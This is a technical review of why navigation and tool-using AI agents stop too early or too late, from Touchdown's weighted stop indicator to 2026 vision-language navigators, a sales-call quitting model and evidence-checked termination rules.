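An agent's success rate depends on both its decision to stop and its earlier choices of direction. In *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023) separated the two using a related dataset with longer routes. They shortened each route and its instructions to end at the same point, forced the agent along the correct path to that point, and measured the probability it assigned to stopping.

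They ran 8,221 such tests on HAMT, a strong agent at the time, with three endings for the directions:

- With an added sentence such as "This is your destination", the average probability of stopping was 0.72.
- When the directions simply ended, it was 0.65.
- When the directions went on to describe one more move, it was much lower. The estimated difference from the other endings was 0.36.

The agent stood in the same place and saw the same images each time, so the wording caused the difference. Its probability of stopping also stayed fairly constant on routes of 2 to 20 points, which suggests that HAMT was not just counting steps. Two older agents depended more on being explicitly told to stop. *Supplementary for Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents* reports that their probability of stopping was 0.66 and 0.63 with the added sentence but 0.47 without it.

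HAMT was much worse at using landmarks. An instruction to walk towards a visible object, such as a chair, raised the probability of moving in roughly the right direction by only 0.07. This matters for stopping because directions often identify the goal by nearby objects.

The stop tests always put the agent in the right place. HAMT tends to stop there when its directions run out, but the tests don't measure whether it would keep walking if the directions ran out in the wrong room. Its weak response to objects gives little reason to expect that it would.

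## Touchdown: giving the stop decision its own module

A Room-to-Room agent reaches its goal in about five moves, so it has few chances to stop too early. *Touchdown* (Chen, Suhr and colleagues, 2018) uses much longer routes through city streets. It links 29,641 Street View panoramas of New York into a graph and provides 9,326 sets of written directions through it. The average route passes through 35 panoramas.

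The agent can move forward, turn left, turn right or stop, and it succeeds if it stops at the goal panorama or one next to it. Chen and colleagues cut their routes at random lengths of 35 to 45 panoramas, keeping the shorter leftovers. Most routes therefore end in the middle of a block, a deliberate choice that made the instruction writers describe exactly where to stop. They could not mention street names or any other text in the pictures, so they wrote about fire hydrants, parked cars and the colours of buildings.

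People following the directions also had to find a teddy bear hidden at the end of the route, and experienced ones succeeded 92% of the time. The best of the first agents didn't have to find the bear, but it completed only 10.7% of the test routes. Mehta, Artzi and colleagues (2020) rebuilt that agent in *Retouchdown* and got 12.8%. At the time, the best Room-to-Room agent succeeded in 55% of episodes in unseen buildings.

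### Why stopping is unlike turning

Xiang, Wang and Wang designed their system for Touchdown. They separate stop from the other actions because an agent can't undo a premature stop, and they give two more reasons.

Stopping is rare in the training data. A demonstration with 35 panoramas contains at least 34 examples of carrying on and only one of stopping. A network that always carries on therefore gets about 97% of these decisions right but never completes a route.

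The other is that stopping requires a different judgement. To choose which way to go, the agent has to plan ahead, matching the next part of the directions to the streets in front of it. To stop, it has to judge whether it has followed all the directions and whether its surroundings match the described destination.

### A stop indicator and a weighted loss

Xiang and colleagues started with an ordinary recurrent agent that takes in the directions, the current picture and its own previous action. They replaced its single list of actions with two small output layers, a stop indicator and a direction module, both of which also receive the step number. At every step, the stop indicator gives the probabilities of stopping and continuing. If the agent continues, it moves forward automatically unless it is at a junction (a panorama with more than two neighbours), where the direction module chooses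 between going forward, left and right.

The stop indicator learns from demonstrations by minimizing this loss, written here with separate labels for stopping and continuing:

L = −Σₜ [ cₜ log pₜ(continue) + λ sₜ log pₜ(stop) ]

The sum runs over the steps t of a demonstration. The label cₜ is 1 where the demonstration continues and 0 where it stops, and sₜ is the reverse, so only one of the two terms counts at each step. The values pₜ are the stop indicator's probabilities. The negative logarithm makes the penalty zero when the correct answer gets a probability of 1, and larger as that probability falls. The weight λ, which worked best at 20, multiplies the penalty at the one step where the agent should stop.

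The weight raises the probability that the network gives to stop. A network that couldn't tell the goal from any other place would have to give stop the same probability everywhere. With 34 examples of continuing and one of stopping, the unweighted loss is lowest when that probability is 1/35, or about 3%. With λ = 20, the weighted loss is lowest at 20/54, or 37%.

The direction module uses the same kind of loss, but unweighted. Training minimizes a mixture of the two losses, and the best mixture was 60% direction loss and 40% stopping loss.

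### What each part contributed

The table shows results on the development set of 1,391 routes. Distance is the average number of moves between where the agent ended and the goal.

| Version | Routes completed | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 15.33% | 18.6 |
| Full system | 19.48% | 17.1 |
| Full system without a separate stop indicator | 15.40% | 18.3 |
| Full system, choosing directions at every step | 15.18% | 18.2 |
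| Full system without extra weight on stops | 12.65% | 21.6 |

Removing any one part cancelled the whole improvement. Without the extra weight on stops, the system did worse than the ordinary agent, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to a bias toward continuing, the far more common answer. A separate module alone is therefore not enough. It is less clear whether weighting alone would be enough, because they don't say whether the version without a separate stop indicator still gave stops extra weight.

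The stop indicator also needs to share most of the network with the direction module. When Xiang and colleagues trained two separate networks, the agent ended an average of 17.7 moves from the goal, almost as close as with the shared network, but completed only 13.71% of routes. Learning to follow the route seems to help the network recognise the end.

On the test set, the full system raised completion from 14.13% to 16.68%, a smaller gain than on the development set, where Xiang and colleagues had tuned the weights. Their module also raised completion for two older agents, from 9.65% to 11.50% for one and from 9.65% to 12.63% for the other, RCONCAT. The improvement is consistent, but its size is uncertain. *Not All Actions Are Equal*, an earlier version of the work, reported 12.07% for RCONCAT on the same test set without the module, so results can differ by two or three points between versions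 of the same experiment.

### Perfect directions or a perfect stop

Xiang and colleagues then replaced one of the two learned modules with a perfect one and left the other unchanged.

| Directions | Stop | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | 19.48% |
| Perfect | Learned | 30.63% |
| Learned | Perfect | 61.04% |

An agent with perfect directions never leaves the route, so it fails only when it doesn't stop in the right place, which happened more than two-thirds of the time. Even when it succeeded, it may not have recognised the destination. An agent that followed the correct route and always stopped at the 40th panorama would succeed on routes of 39, 40 or 41 panoramas, or 27% of the lengths from 35 to 45.

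The perfect stop is harder to interpret. It ends the episode exactly when the agent reaches the goal, so it corrects both missed and premature stops. But like the oracle success rate, it also counts a run as successful when the agent passes the goal by luck, so the 61% doesn't measure how often the agent followed its directions correctly.

The other two results allow a rough estimate of how much luck contributed. If following the route and stopping correctly are independent, the share of routes completed is the product of their success rates. Dividing 19.48% by 30.63% then gives a 64% success rate for following the route. This is close to the 61% with a perfect stop, so lucky passes aren't needed to explain the 61%. But if the agent does both better on easy routes, the true rate is lower than 64% and luck could account for more of the 61%. Testing a randomly walking agent with a perfect stop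 would help settle this, but the paper doesn't include that test.

The experiment also doesn't show that a better stop indicator could reach 61%, because the perfect indicator was given the goal's location. But experienced human followers succeeded 92% of the time, which suggests that most of the directions contain enough information to find the goal.

Schumann and Riezler (2022) ran a cleaner test in *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas*. They divided the task into facing the right way at the start, choosing directions and stopping, then gave a newer agent perfect answers for two of these and measured its performance on the third. When they tested stopping, the agent was always on the correct route, so the result didn't depend on luck in finding the goal. The table gives success rates on the Touchdown test set, whose routes run through the same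 streets as the training routes.

| Part left to the agent | With pictures | Without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Facing the right way | 91.5% | 57.0% |
| Choosing directions | 81.1% | 73.3% |
| Stopping | 40.2% | 38.8% |

Stopping was by far the weakest part, and pictures barely improved it. In a part of Manhattan held out of training, the agent with pictures scored 35.2% on stopping and the one without scored 34.0%. An agent without pictures can't see a hydrant, but it still has the directions, the step number and the type of each junction, so it can learn, for example, to stop a certain distance after the third junction. Since pictures added so little to this, the agent that had them probably wasn't recognising many destinations.

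### Forty chances to stop too early

Long routes make stopping difficult even for an agent that rarely errs. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of stopping wrongly at each step. After the five moves of a typical Room-to-Room route, the chance that it is still walking is 0.98⁵, or 90%. After 40 steps it is 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%, so the agent stops too early on more than half of its routes, even if it never takes a wrong turn. To reach the goal on 90% of 40-step routes, it could stop wrongly at only about one step in 380.

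The table shows how this affects the trade-off between premature and missed stops. It uses invented numbers for three versions of an agent on a 40-step route, each with perfect directions.

| False-stop chance per step | Chance of stopping at the goal | Premature stops | Missed stops | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 30% | 7.7% | 64.6% | 27.7% |
| 1% | 60% | 33.1% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| 2% | 70% | 55.4% | 13.4% | 31.2% |

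Moving from the top row to the middle one is worthwhile because it prevents many missed stops. Moving from the middle row to the bottom one is not, because a small increase in the false-stop rate applies 40 times, while the better chance at the goal applies once. (The calculation treats each step as independent. Real errors probably cluster in places that resemble the goal.)

Weighting the loss and changing the threshold both shift an agent's balance between missed and premature stops. If a well-trained network would give stop a probability p without the weight, it gives λp / (λp + 1 − p) when stop is weighted by λ. With λ = 20, a probability of 5% becomes 51%. Stopping when the weighted output exceeds 50% is therefore the same as stopping when the unweighted probability exceeds about 4.8%, unless the designer corrects for the weight at run time, as Karim and colleagues did in AlphaNav. A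 larger weight can reduce missed stops and increase premature ones even if the network is no better at recognising the goal.

Xiang and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and found that completion hardly changed across most of them, falling sharply only near 0 and 1. They conclude that the stop probabilities are nearly always very high or very low, so the agent stops only when it is confident. Alternatively, gains and losses may cancel out, as they nearly did when Karim and colleagues varied AlphaNav's threshold. Counting premature and missed stops separately would distinguish the two explanations, but Xiang and colleagues report only overall scores.

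They also varied the weight λ. Completion fluctuated but stayed above the ordinary agent's until λ reached 80, when completion dropped sharply. They report that an agent with λ = 0 did about as well as the ordinary agent. This doesn't fit the formula, because with no penalty for missing a stop, the stop indicator should have learned never to stop.

### A second hydrant and a pay station

Two routes from the development set illustrate the ordinary agent's error. On both, the ordinary agent was on the right path, while the full system stopped correctly.

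On one route, the destination had a black fire hydrant. The ordinary agent failed to recognise the destination, walked on and stopped further along, where another black hydrant was visible.

On the other route, the directions mentioned a parking pay station on the right and told the agent to stop "slightly past it". The agent recognised the pay station but stopped there immediately instead of continuing past it. A better image recogniser would not have prevented this mistake, though it might have prevented the late stop.

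Xiang and colleagues chose these examples because their system succeeded, so they illustrate the two errors without showing how common each is.

*Talk2Nav* (2019), a navigation system for long routes, uses an indicator that signals each time the agent reaches a landmark. The agent then moves on to the next part of the directions, or stops if none remain. A route with four landmarks could therefore give the agent four examples of arriving to learn from, instead of one.

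In *VELMA*, Schumann, Zhu and colleagues (2023) addressed a different fault in the training data. Training an agent to copy a demonstration exactly penalizes it for stopping one panorama from the goal, although the benchmark counts that as a success. They built an agent from a language model that receives text descriptions of its surroundings. For about half of its training, they used student forcing but treated the agent's own route as correct if it stopped close enough to the goal. This raised completion by 2.9 percentage points.

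The trained agent also learned to handle directions such as "Stop at X. If you see Y you have gone too far." It walked past the uncertain stopping place until Y appeared, then turned around and went back, which let it check its position before stopping. The agent completed 26.4% of the Touchdown test routes in an area where it had not trained.

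## Navigators built on language models in 2026: where the stop decision still fails

Most of the navigation agents described so far had only a few thousand routes to learn from. Many newer ones start from a vision-language model, which has already learned what a sink or a staircase looks like from large collections of pictures and text. Success rates have risen a great deal, but stopping in the wrong place, or not at all, is still one of the most common ways to fail. Difficulty recognising the goal may not fully explain why the older agents missed their stops.

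### Walking past the object

Liu and colleagues studied this failure in object search. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model to copy a hand-written expert, then tested it on 3,000 episodes in new buildings, where it had to find kinds of objects that had never been goals in its training.

The resulting policy came within 0.25 metres of the goal in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%. The researchers then trained the same model again on the same demonstrations, but with a short text before each action. The text listed the objects in view and gave the distance to the goal if it was among them. In both training and testing, the text came from the simulator's labels. This version succeeded in 89% of episodes.

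| How the episode ended | Images only | Images and correct text |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 52.3% | 89.3% |
| Reached the goal, stopped elsewhere | 6.1% | 0% |
| Reached the goal, never stopped | 17.9% | 4.6% |
| Never reached the goal, stopped | 16.9% | 0% |
| Never reached the goal, never stopped | 6.8% | 6.1% |

With the text, the policy never stopped in a wrong place, and all its remaining failures were timeouts. It also reached the goal more often, largely because it no longer stopped at the wrong object.

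However, the text nearly gave the policy the answer, because it reported distance in bands and one band ended at 0.25 metres, the limit for a successful stop. The experiment therefore shows that the policy could search well and could learn to act on a reliable sign of arrival, but not how much of the gap a robot could close with only a camera.

### Is stopping a perception problem?

Liu and colleagues conclude that these policies fail at perception, because they can't determine whether the goal is in view or how far away it is. Navigation to given coordinates offers a second test of that claim, because the robot can detect its arrival without recognising anything. It gets a goal such as "8 metres ahead and 3 to the left", its sensors update this position after every move, and it only has to check whether the distance has fallen below the limit.

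Stopping is nearly solved in this task. In 2020, Wijmans and colleagues trained such agents on 2.5 billion frames of simulated experience and called them near-perfect in the title of their paper, *DD-PPO*. In experiments by Partsey and colleagues and by Datta and colleagues, agents that knew their exact position nearly always succeeded, while an agent trained without it usually failed, even though it ended close to the goal.

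Both tasks support the claim, at least if "perception" covers any information about whether the robot has arrived. A network with reliable information about arrival learns to stop without much trouble.

Poor object recognition explains only part of the stopping problem. Liu and colleagues also tested a slightly larger model from the same family without any navigation training, and it named the goal in 83% of the frames where the goal was in view. The ability to recognise objects was largely present before navigation training, but copying demonstrations had not connected it to the stop action. The expert explores in the same way whatever the goal, so a policy that copies it can learn to search for anything. But each demonstration contains only one stop, always at a training object.

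### One model to look and another to act

Their system, STOPWATCH, therefore splits the work between two models. At each step, a perception model with 4 billion parameters uses the recent images to generate the kind of text that the simulator supplied in the experiment. The text lists up to 16 kinds of object and gives the goal's distance as one of five bands, from under half a metre to over four metres. A policy model with 2 billion parameters uses the text and the images to choose whether to go forward, turn or stop. The two models are trained separately on labels from the simulated buildings, so every frame of a demonstration helps train the system to recognise objects.

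On a corrected version of the test, a policy without any text succeeded in 63.6% of episodes. Success fell to 50.7% when a single model wrote the text and then acted on it, but rose to 69.6% when one model wrote the text and another acted on it. Most of the gain over the policy without text came from the list of objects, which gave 68.7% by itself. Estimated distances without the list lowered success to 60.1%.

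The system had the highest success rate on all six benchmarks in the comparison. On the corrected test, its closest competitor was LightNav-0, a single fine-tuned model that succeeded in 60.8% of episodes. The two came within 0.25 metres of the goal about equally often (77.4% of episodes for the new system and 75.7% for LightNav-0), but the new system succeeded in 90% of those episodes and LightNav-0 in 80%. In one episode, LightNav-0 came within a centimetre of the rug it was looking for, but kept going and stopped 1.3 metres away.

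Perception errors still limited the new system. Correcting the distances in its text would have raised success from 69.6% to 78.6%, and correcting the object list as well would have raised it to 91.6%. The expert that produced the demonstrations reached 96.1%.

### When the agent is right and the label is wrong

Some of these apparent failures are faults in the test. The main object-search benchmark counts a stop as correct only if the object's label matches the goal word, and the people who labelled the buildings used different words for the same object. A robot looking for a couch could therefore fail by stopping at one labelled "sofa". Other objects had no label or the wrong one.

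Liu and colleagues merged 2,408 labels into 540 kinds of object and checked the labels by hand against images of the rooms. They then dropped the 23% of the 3,000 episodes that wrong labels affected. Their expert's success rate rose from 72% under the original rules to 96% under the corrected ones. The errors also penalised better agents more, because an agent that finds more real couches makes more correct stops that the test can wrongly reject. The correction added 13 points to LightNav-0's success rate and 16 to the two-model system's, which widened the two-model system's lead from 6.4 points to 8.8.

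Wrong labels may also have exaggerated the effect of text in the text experiment, which used all 3,000 episodes. The text and the scoring relied on the same labels, so a policy that read the text could score a success at a mislabelled object. On the corrected test, the difference between no text and correct text was 28 points (63.6% against 91.6%) instead of 37. The comparison is rough because the training runs were different, but the effect remains large.

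Strict rules about where the robot must stop cause similar trouble. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked a volunteer to steer through 100 object-search episodes using the same images and actions as their agents. The volunteer believed that more than 95% of the attempts had succeeded. Only 43% counted as successes under the benchmark's original rule, which requires a stop within 0.1 metres of an approved viewpoint. Extending the limit to 1 metre raised this to 85%, and also accepting stops where the object had recently been in view raised it to 97%.

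The same problem affects their results for AI agents, because a count of "missed" or "wrong" stops in object search is only as reliable as its labels. Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, failed in 63 of 300 object-search episodes under the 1-metre rule, but a review found the target visible in 39 of those 63. Another run of the same model did the review without a human check, and a visible target doesn't prove that the agent had properly approached it.

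### Following directions: stopping before the goal is near

Agents that follow written directions more often stop without ever coming near the goal. AlphaNav, the small navigator that stops when its estimated probability of being near the goal exceeds 0.9, is an example. Karim and colleagues sorted its episodes in 11 new buildings, averaging over three training runs. In 34.0% of episodes, it stopped without making any decision within 3 metres of the goal. In another 8.9%, it passed within 3 metres and still failed. Most of its failures ended more than 5 metres from the goal.

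They also replaced the learned stop, the learned route or both with perfect ones in one of the trained models.

| Route | Learned stop | Perfect stop |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| Perfect | 84.6% | 99.7% |

A perfect route added 31.0 points, compared with 18.9 for a perfect stop. This reverses the 2020 result from Touchdown, where a perfect stop helped far more than perfect directions. The comparison slightly favors the route, because the perfect route always led from the agent's current position to the goal. If the agent walked past the goal, the route led it back, so a single missed stop rarely made it fail.

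### Why a better threshold recovers so little

An obvious remedy for premature stops is to adjust the threshold. In Karim and colleagues' training data, examples far from the goal outnumbered those near it by 4.64 to one. To correct for this source of bias, they had already multiplied the penalty for errors on the near examples by 4.64. As in the Touchdown system, this weighting makes the network overestimate the chance that it should stop.

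Dividing the odds of a stop by 4.64 removes this bias and turns an output of 0.9 into a probability of 0.66. AlphaNav stops only when the corrected probability reaches 0.9, which requires a raw output of about 0.977.

This stricter rule raised success by only 1.2 points. Karim and colleagues then used the test results to choose the best possible threshold for each building. Even with that unfair advantage, the model that succeeded 72.5% of the time with a perfect stop succeeded only 54.7% of the time.

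Replaying recorded episodes could test only thresholds of 0.9 or lower, which make the agent stop even earlier. A third of its episodes already ended before it got near the goal, and the perfect stop gained much of its advantage by letting those episodes continue. A threshold above 0.9 would also let some of them continue, but the agent would miss more correct stops.

Better-calibrated probabilities didn't help either. A different training recipe halved the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies, but the success rate hardly changed, at 53.2%. The agent stopped more than 5 metres from the goal in 33.3% of episodes, compared with 32.9% before. The new probabilities were no more useful for distinguishing the right doorway from the wrong one when the choice mattered.

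The stop decision also depended heavily on the agent's memory of earlier views. AlphaNav normally keeps eight past images. In a test on 300 episodes in familiar buildings, keeping only four cut success from 62.7% to 18.0%, and when the agent kept none, it never stopped. Because it had always trained with eight images, part of this drop may come from the unfamiliar input.

### What the gap in published scores leaves out

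Karim and colleagues also collected published results on the same benchmark, a version of Room-to-Room in which the robot moves freely instead of jumping between fixed points. In all 22 entries, success was 5.0 to 13.3 points lower than oracle success. The table shows five navigators built on language models, including NaVid, an early one, and Efficient-VLN v2, which had the highest success rate.

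| System | Parameters | Oracle success | Success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid | 7 billion | 49.1% | 37.4% | 11.7 |
| StreamVLN | 7 billion | 62.5% | 52.8% | 9.7 |
| AlphaNav | 2 billion | 62.2% | 53.3% | 8.9 |
| Qwen-RobotNav | 4 billion | 73.6% | 66.9% | 6.7 |
| Efficient-VLN v2 | 8 billion | 78.2% | 73.2% | 5.0 |

The better systems fail in fewer of the episodes where they come near the goal. NaVid succeeded in 76% of those episodes and Efficient-VLN v2 in 94%, close to the 96% that people achieved in the original Room-to-Room.

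But this gap leaves out most premature stops. Oracle success is measured only on the path the agent walked, which a premature stop cuts short. The AlphaNav model in the stop experiment had an oracle success rate of 62.2%, but it reached 72.5% when a perfect stop let it keep walking. The usual scores therefore didn't show about ten points of improvement, though some of those extra successes were probably lucky passes.

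### General models without navigation training

Some recent agents use a general-purpose model with no navigation training. In *Uni-LaViRA* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a direction at each step. A smaller model marked a target on the view in that direction, and ordinary path-planning software drove the robot there. The researchers ran 1,800 trials over six benchmarks and sorted the failures by where the robot went and where it ended.

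The largest group, 17.7% of all trials, were early stops at a wrong target, on average 11 metres from the goal. In another 9.6%, the robot reached the goal area but didn't stop there. Both rates varied by task. Early stops made up 34% of trials on a benchmark with long directions and 26% on Room-to-Room. Missed stops were most common in object search, at 17% and 10% on its two benchmarks.

These counts depend on how failures are sorted. On a drone benchmark, oracle success was 67% but success was only 40%, because the drone often flew over its target without recognising it from above. That 27-point gap is larger than the share of missed stops in either object-search benchmark, so many of the drone's misses must have been sorted into another category.

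The system has two safeguards against stopping early. First, before ending an episode, the model can mark its position as a candidate and check the goal condition again. Ding and colleagues don't report how the system performs without this check. The second safeguard is a checklist. An earlier version of the system often stopped at the first landmark that matched, having forgotten the rest of the directions. The new version breaks the directions into items and rewrites the list at every step, and the software rejects any item marked complete without a supporting observation. Newman and colleagues suggested a similar stopping rule for text, one that tracks which parts of the input the output has covered.

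Removing the checklist lowered success on Room-to-Room from 60.7% to 49.3%. Removing the system's ability to return to an earlier point lowered it to 50.0%, and removing both lowered it to 49.0%. A list of unfinished items therefore seems to help only if the robot can go back and finish them.

Zhou and colleagues used an even simpler set-up. Their agents had no map or planner, only one tool that returned a camera image and another that moved or stopped the robot. On 100 Room-to-Room episodes, averaged over three runs, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 83.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 82.3%, while a human tester succeeded in 94%. Opus 5.5's oracle success rate, which counts every episode where the agent came near enough to the goal at any point, was 84.7%. That is only 2.4 points above its actual success rate, so it rarely came near the goal without stopping there. For the weaker Claude Haiku 5.5,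 the gap between the two rates was 9.3 points.

They went through the 18 failures from one Opus 5.5 run, again using the model itself as the reviewer. All 18 ended with a voluntary stop, and only five of the routes had come within 3 metres of the goal. The review attributed seven failures to choosing the wrong object or turn, four to searches that kept spreading outwards, and two to obstacles that the robot couldn't detect. In the other five, the route was essentially right and the error was in the stop itself. In one of these, the agent stopped in front of a bar counter 3.03 metres from the goal, three centimetres too far away.

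In 15 of the 18 closing messages, the agent wrote that it could not confirm its arrival. A guess on the last action carries no penalty under the usual scores, but in seven of the runs the agent guessed with more than 400 of its 500 actions left, which it could have used to keep looking.

A benchmark that scores only the agent's answers can miss such failures. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) sent an agent to find an object and then asked it multiple-choice questions about what lay along the way. It reached none of its 200 targets but answered 45.5% of the questions correctly, almost the same as the 45.4% the model scored without seeing any images.

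### Looking back before stopping

*C²Nav* describes a stop check that has the model compare two places instead of judging one alone. Once the robot is on the last part of its directions, the software first checks whether the current view fits the described destination and whether the journey so far fits the directions. If the answer is still unclear, the software retrieves an image from a fixed distance back along the route, and the model chooses which of the two places fits the destination better. The software can repeat the comparison with the images in the opposite order, and if the answers disagree, the robot doesn't stop. The software can also store a rejected place and send the robot back there if later views make that place look more likely.

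The reasoning is that a yes-or-no answer depends on how readily the model says yes, while a comparison depends mainly on which place has more evidence. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 Room-to-Room episodes.

| Version | Came within 3 metres | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 41 | 31 |
| Without any of the arrival checks | 37 | 29 |
| Without walking back | 36 | 26 |
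| Yes-or-no judgement instead of comparison | 28 | 21 |

Replacing the comparison with a yes-or-no judgement led to ten fewer successes. It also reduced the number of episodes in which the robot came near the goal, as one would expect if the robot was stopping too early. The smaller differences mean little, because each version ran only once and removing only the walk back appeared to do more harm than removing all the arrival checks.

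Comparing two places also can't show that both are wrong. A robot in the wrong wing of the building may find that the current room fits "stop by the bed" better than the corridor behind it, and stop there with more confidence than before. Even the full system failed in ten of the 41 episodes in which it came near the goal. With GPT-5.5 as the model, it failed in ten of 54.

### Why the two tasks fail in different ways

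The difference between the tasks makes sense given the information the robot gets in each. An object search has no natural end, so the robot has a reason to stop only if it recognises the object. Otherwise it keeps exploring, so weak recognition leads to missed stops.

A robot on the wrong route still reaches the end of its written directions. It then looks for something that matches the last phrase, and it may find a match in the wrong place because most buildings have more than one doorway, bed or staircase. HAMT, the older agent that Yang and colleagues tested, was also more likely to stop once its directions ran out. In 11 of the 18 failures that Zhou and colleagues examined, the agent chose the most obvious match at a junction and never reversed that choice.

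The balance between missed stops and wrong stops can change within the same task, however. In the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, the policy without text reached the object and then failed in 24.0% of episodes, and stopped without reaching it in 16.9%. In their finished system, these rates were 7.9% and 18.5%. The comparison is approximate because the training and test episodes differed, but the improvement came almost entirely from fewer missed stops. Of the finished system's 703 failures, 241 came from reporting a goal that was not in view and only 62 from overlooking a visible one.

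A perception model that detects more goals can make this worse. The researchers also tested other perception models, supplying correct distances each time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna detected 90% of visible goals, compared with 78% for their own model, but it also reported more objects that weren't in the labels. The robot succeeded in 72.9% of episodes with GPT-6 Luna and 78.6% with their own model. The larger GPT-6 Astra detected 96% of visible goals and raised success to 81.4%, but it took at least nine times as long per step.

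## Language-model agents: the same ideas tested on conversations and tool use

Language-model agents that hold conversations or use software tools make the same two errors as the robots. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides these agents' failures into ten kinds, including continuing after the task is complete and stopping before it is. Researchers have recently tried several of the older remedies on these agents. One of the most direct tests comes from telephone sales, where each minute costs money, as each offer does in house-selling.

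### Deciding when to give up on a sales call

Telephone salespeople have to decide how long to stay on a call that is going badly. Manzoor and colleagues studied 11,627 calls in which a European telecommunications firm offered its mobile customers a new electricity contract. Only 5.5% ended in a sale. The failed calls averaged just under three minutes and took up 82% of the time spent on the phone.

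They treated each call as an optimal stopping problem whose state is the transcript so far. A language model, which never talks to the customer, reads the transcript after 60 seconds and again after 90, and outputs "wait" or "quit".

To weigh time against sales, they gave a sale a value of 1 and valued each second by the sales it would produce, on average, if spent on a new call. With a success rate of 5.5% and an average call of 195 seconds, a second is worth about 0.00028 of a sale. After the first minute, a failed call goes on for another 109 seconds on average and a successful one for another 570. If the only choices at that point are to quit or stay to the end, staying is worthwhile when the chance of a sale exceeds about 3.5%.

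The salespeople often stayed on calls too long, so instead of copying their decisions, Manzoor and colleagues worked out the best decision for each call from its recorded outcome. It was best to quit a failed call at the first opportunity and to stay on a call that ended in a sale, since even the longest successful call, at 52 minutes, cost less than a sale was worth. They then trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to output the best decision at each point from the transcript so far.

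These training answers use hindsight, but the model receives only what the speakers have said so far. It has to learn how often calls that begin similarly end in failure, much as Longstaff and Schwartz's curve averages over many simulated futures. The training data also included moments after the best time to quit, so that the model would learn to still quit if it had missed that time.

Finally, Manzoor and colleagues chose how confident the model must be to quit at each decision point. They set these thresholds on a separate set of calls, working backwards from the last point, as in the stopping recursion.

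### What the model saved and what it lost

They tested the model on 2,438 other recorded calls, which had taken 128 hours and produced 132 sales. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the salespeople spend the time saved on new calls of average length and success rate.

| Who decides | Hours saved | Original sales kept | Expected sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salespeople | 0 | 132 | 132 |
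| Model, at 60 and 90 seconds | 46 | 128 | 175 |
| Model, at 30, 60 and 90 seconds | 69 | 110 | about 180 |

With two decision points, the model saved 36% of the time and lost 3% of the sales. Adding a decision at 30 seconds raised the time saved to 54%. The abstract describes this version as preserving nearly all sales, but the paper's breakdown by salesperson adds up to only 110 of the 132 sales, a loss of one in six.

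The extra decision point is therefore barely worthwhile. It saves another 23 hours, enough for about 23 sales at the assumed rate, but loses 18 sales. If the new calls were a quarter less productive than average, the extra decision point would gain nothing. The same breakdown uses separate success rates for stronger and weaker salespeople, and with those rates the 69 hours yield 57 extra sales instead of 70.

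Manzoor and colleagues also applied the model, without retraining, to a campaign six months later for customers of a cheaper brand. With two decision points, it kept 328 of 405 sales, a loss of 19%, compared with 3% earlier. Expected sales still rose by 10%, but the gain depended much more on a ready supply of new customers.

The model quit 75% of the original test calls at one minute, while the salespeople quit 11%. The phrase "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested") was the best predictor of a salesperson quitting, but it came up in the first minute of only 7.4% of failed calls. The model relied on a wider range of signs, such as a customer still asking who was calling.

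A fixed time limit did worse than the salespeople at every length tested. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 to predict whether a call would succeed, and set its thresholds for accuracy rather than for sales and time. This version beat the salespeople but not the stopping model, even when it could decide at all three points. The two versions learned from almost the same answers, so the thresholds probably explain much of the difference. The decision to quit depends on what the remaining time is worth as well as on how likely the call is to fail.

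### Why recordings were enough

This approach requires an outcome for every call and a known cost of time, and the firm could supply both. Waiting must also have no effect on what happens next. The model only listens, so a recording shows exactly what it would have heard if it had waited. Similarly, waiting doesn't affect share prices in the financial stopping problems.

The recordings end where the salesperson or customer hung up, so the model can learn to quit earlier than the salesperson did but not to persist longer. The results also come from replaying old calls, not from a live trial.

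Most tool-using agents lack these advantages. An agent that edits files determines its own next state, so a record of one run doesn't show what a different decision would have led to. The record also may not show whether the work was good.

### Requiring evidence before the agent can finish

When nobody knows how bad a wrong stop would be, a designer can instead specify what evidence the agent must present before it stops. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tested a strict version of this idea, called evidence-carrying termination.

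Suppose a user asks how much a shop's orders rose from March to April. Before the run, someone writes a contract specifying that a complete answer must contain one number, calculated as the difference between the shop's March and April records. To finish, the agent has to submit a certificate with its answer, the tool results that support it and the calculation it used.

A program that doesn't use a language model then checks the certificate. Every required part must be present. Each cited result must exist, come from a successful tool call, and concern the right shop and month. The program also repeats the calculation and compares the answers. If any check fails, it sends the agent back to work with a code that identifies the reason.

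Liu first tested the rule on 288 snapshots of runs that should not have ended. These included incomplete answers, records for the wrong item, and errors in tool calls that seemed to have worked. The rule accepted none of them, while a critic taken from existing agent software accepted 252.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because Liu designed the faults around known requirements, and most of the faults correspond to one of the program's checks. When Liu removed the check for missing parts, the program accepted all 36 answers that had a part missing.

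A more informative test let agents continue after the program rejected a stop. Each run began with either all the evidence collected or some of it missing, and the agent could make up to four decisions and three more tool calls. The table compares the rule with the same critic alone, with that critic inside its usual controller (which can attempt one recovery), and with a language model that judges the full record of the run.

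| Who approves the stop | Unsupported endings, from incomplete starts | Supported completions, all runs | Needless continuation, from complete starts | Average decisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 47 of 66 | 84 of 132 | 0 of 66 | 1.02 |
| Controller | 40 of 66 | 92 of 132 | 0 of 66 | 1.09 |
| Language-model judge | 18 of 66 | 64 of 132 | 21 of 66 | 2.34 |
| Evidence rule | 0 of 66 | 97 of 132 | 0 of 66 | 1.99 |

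The language-model judge approved fewer unsupported endings than the critic or the controller, but it also kept 21 agents working after they had finished. The evidence rule avoided this usual trade-off because the contract defines exactly what counts as complete.

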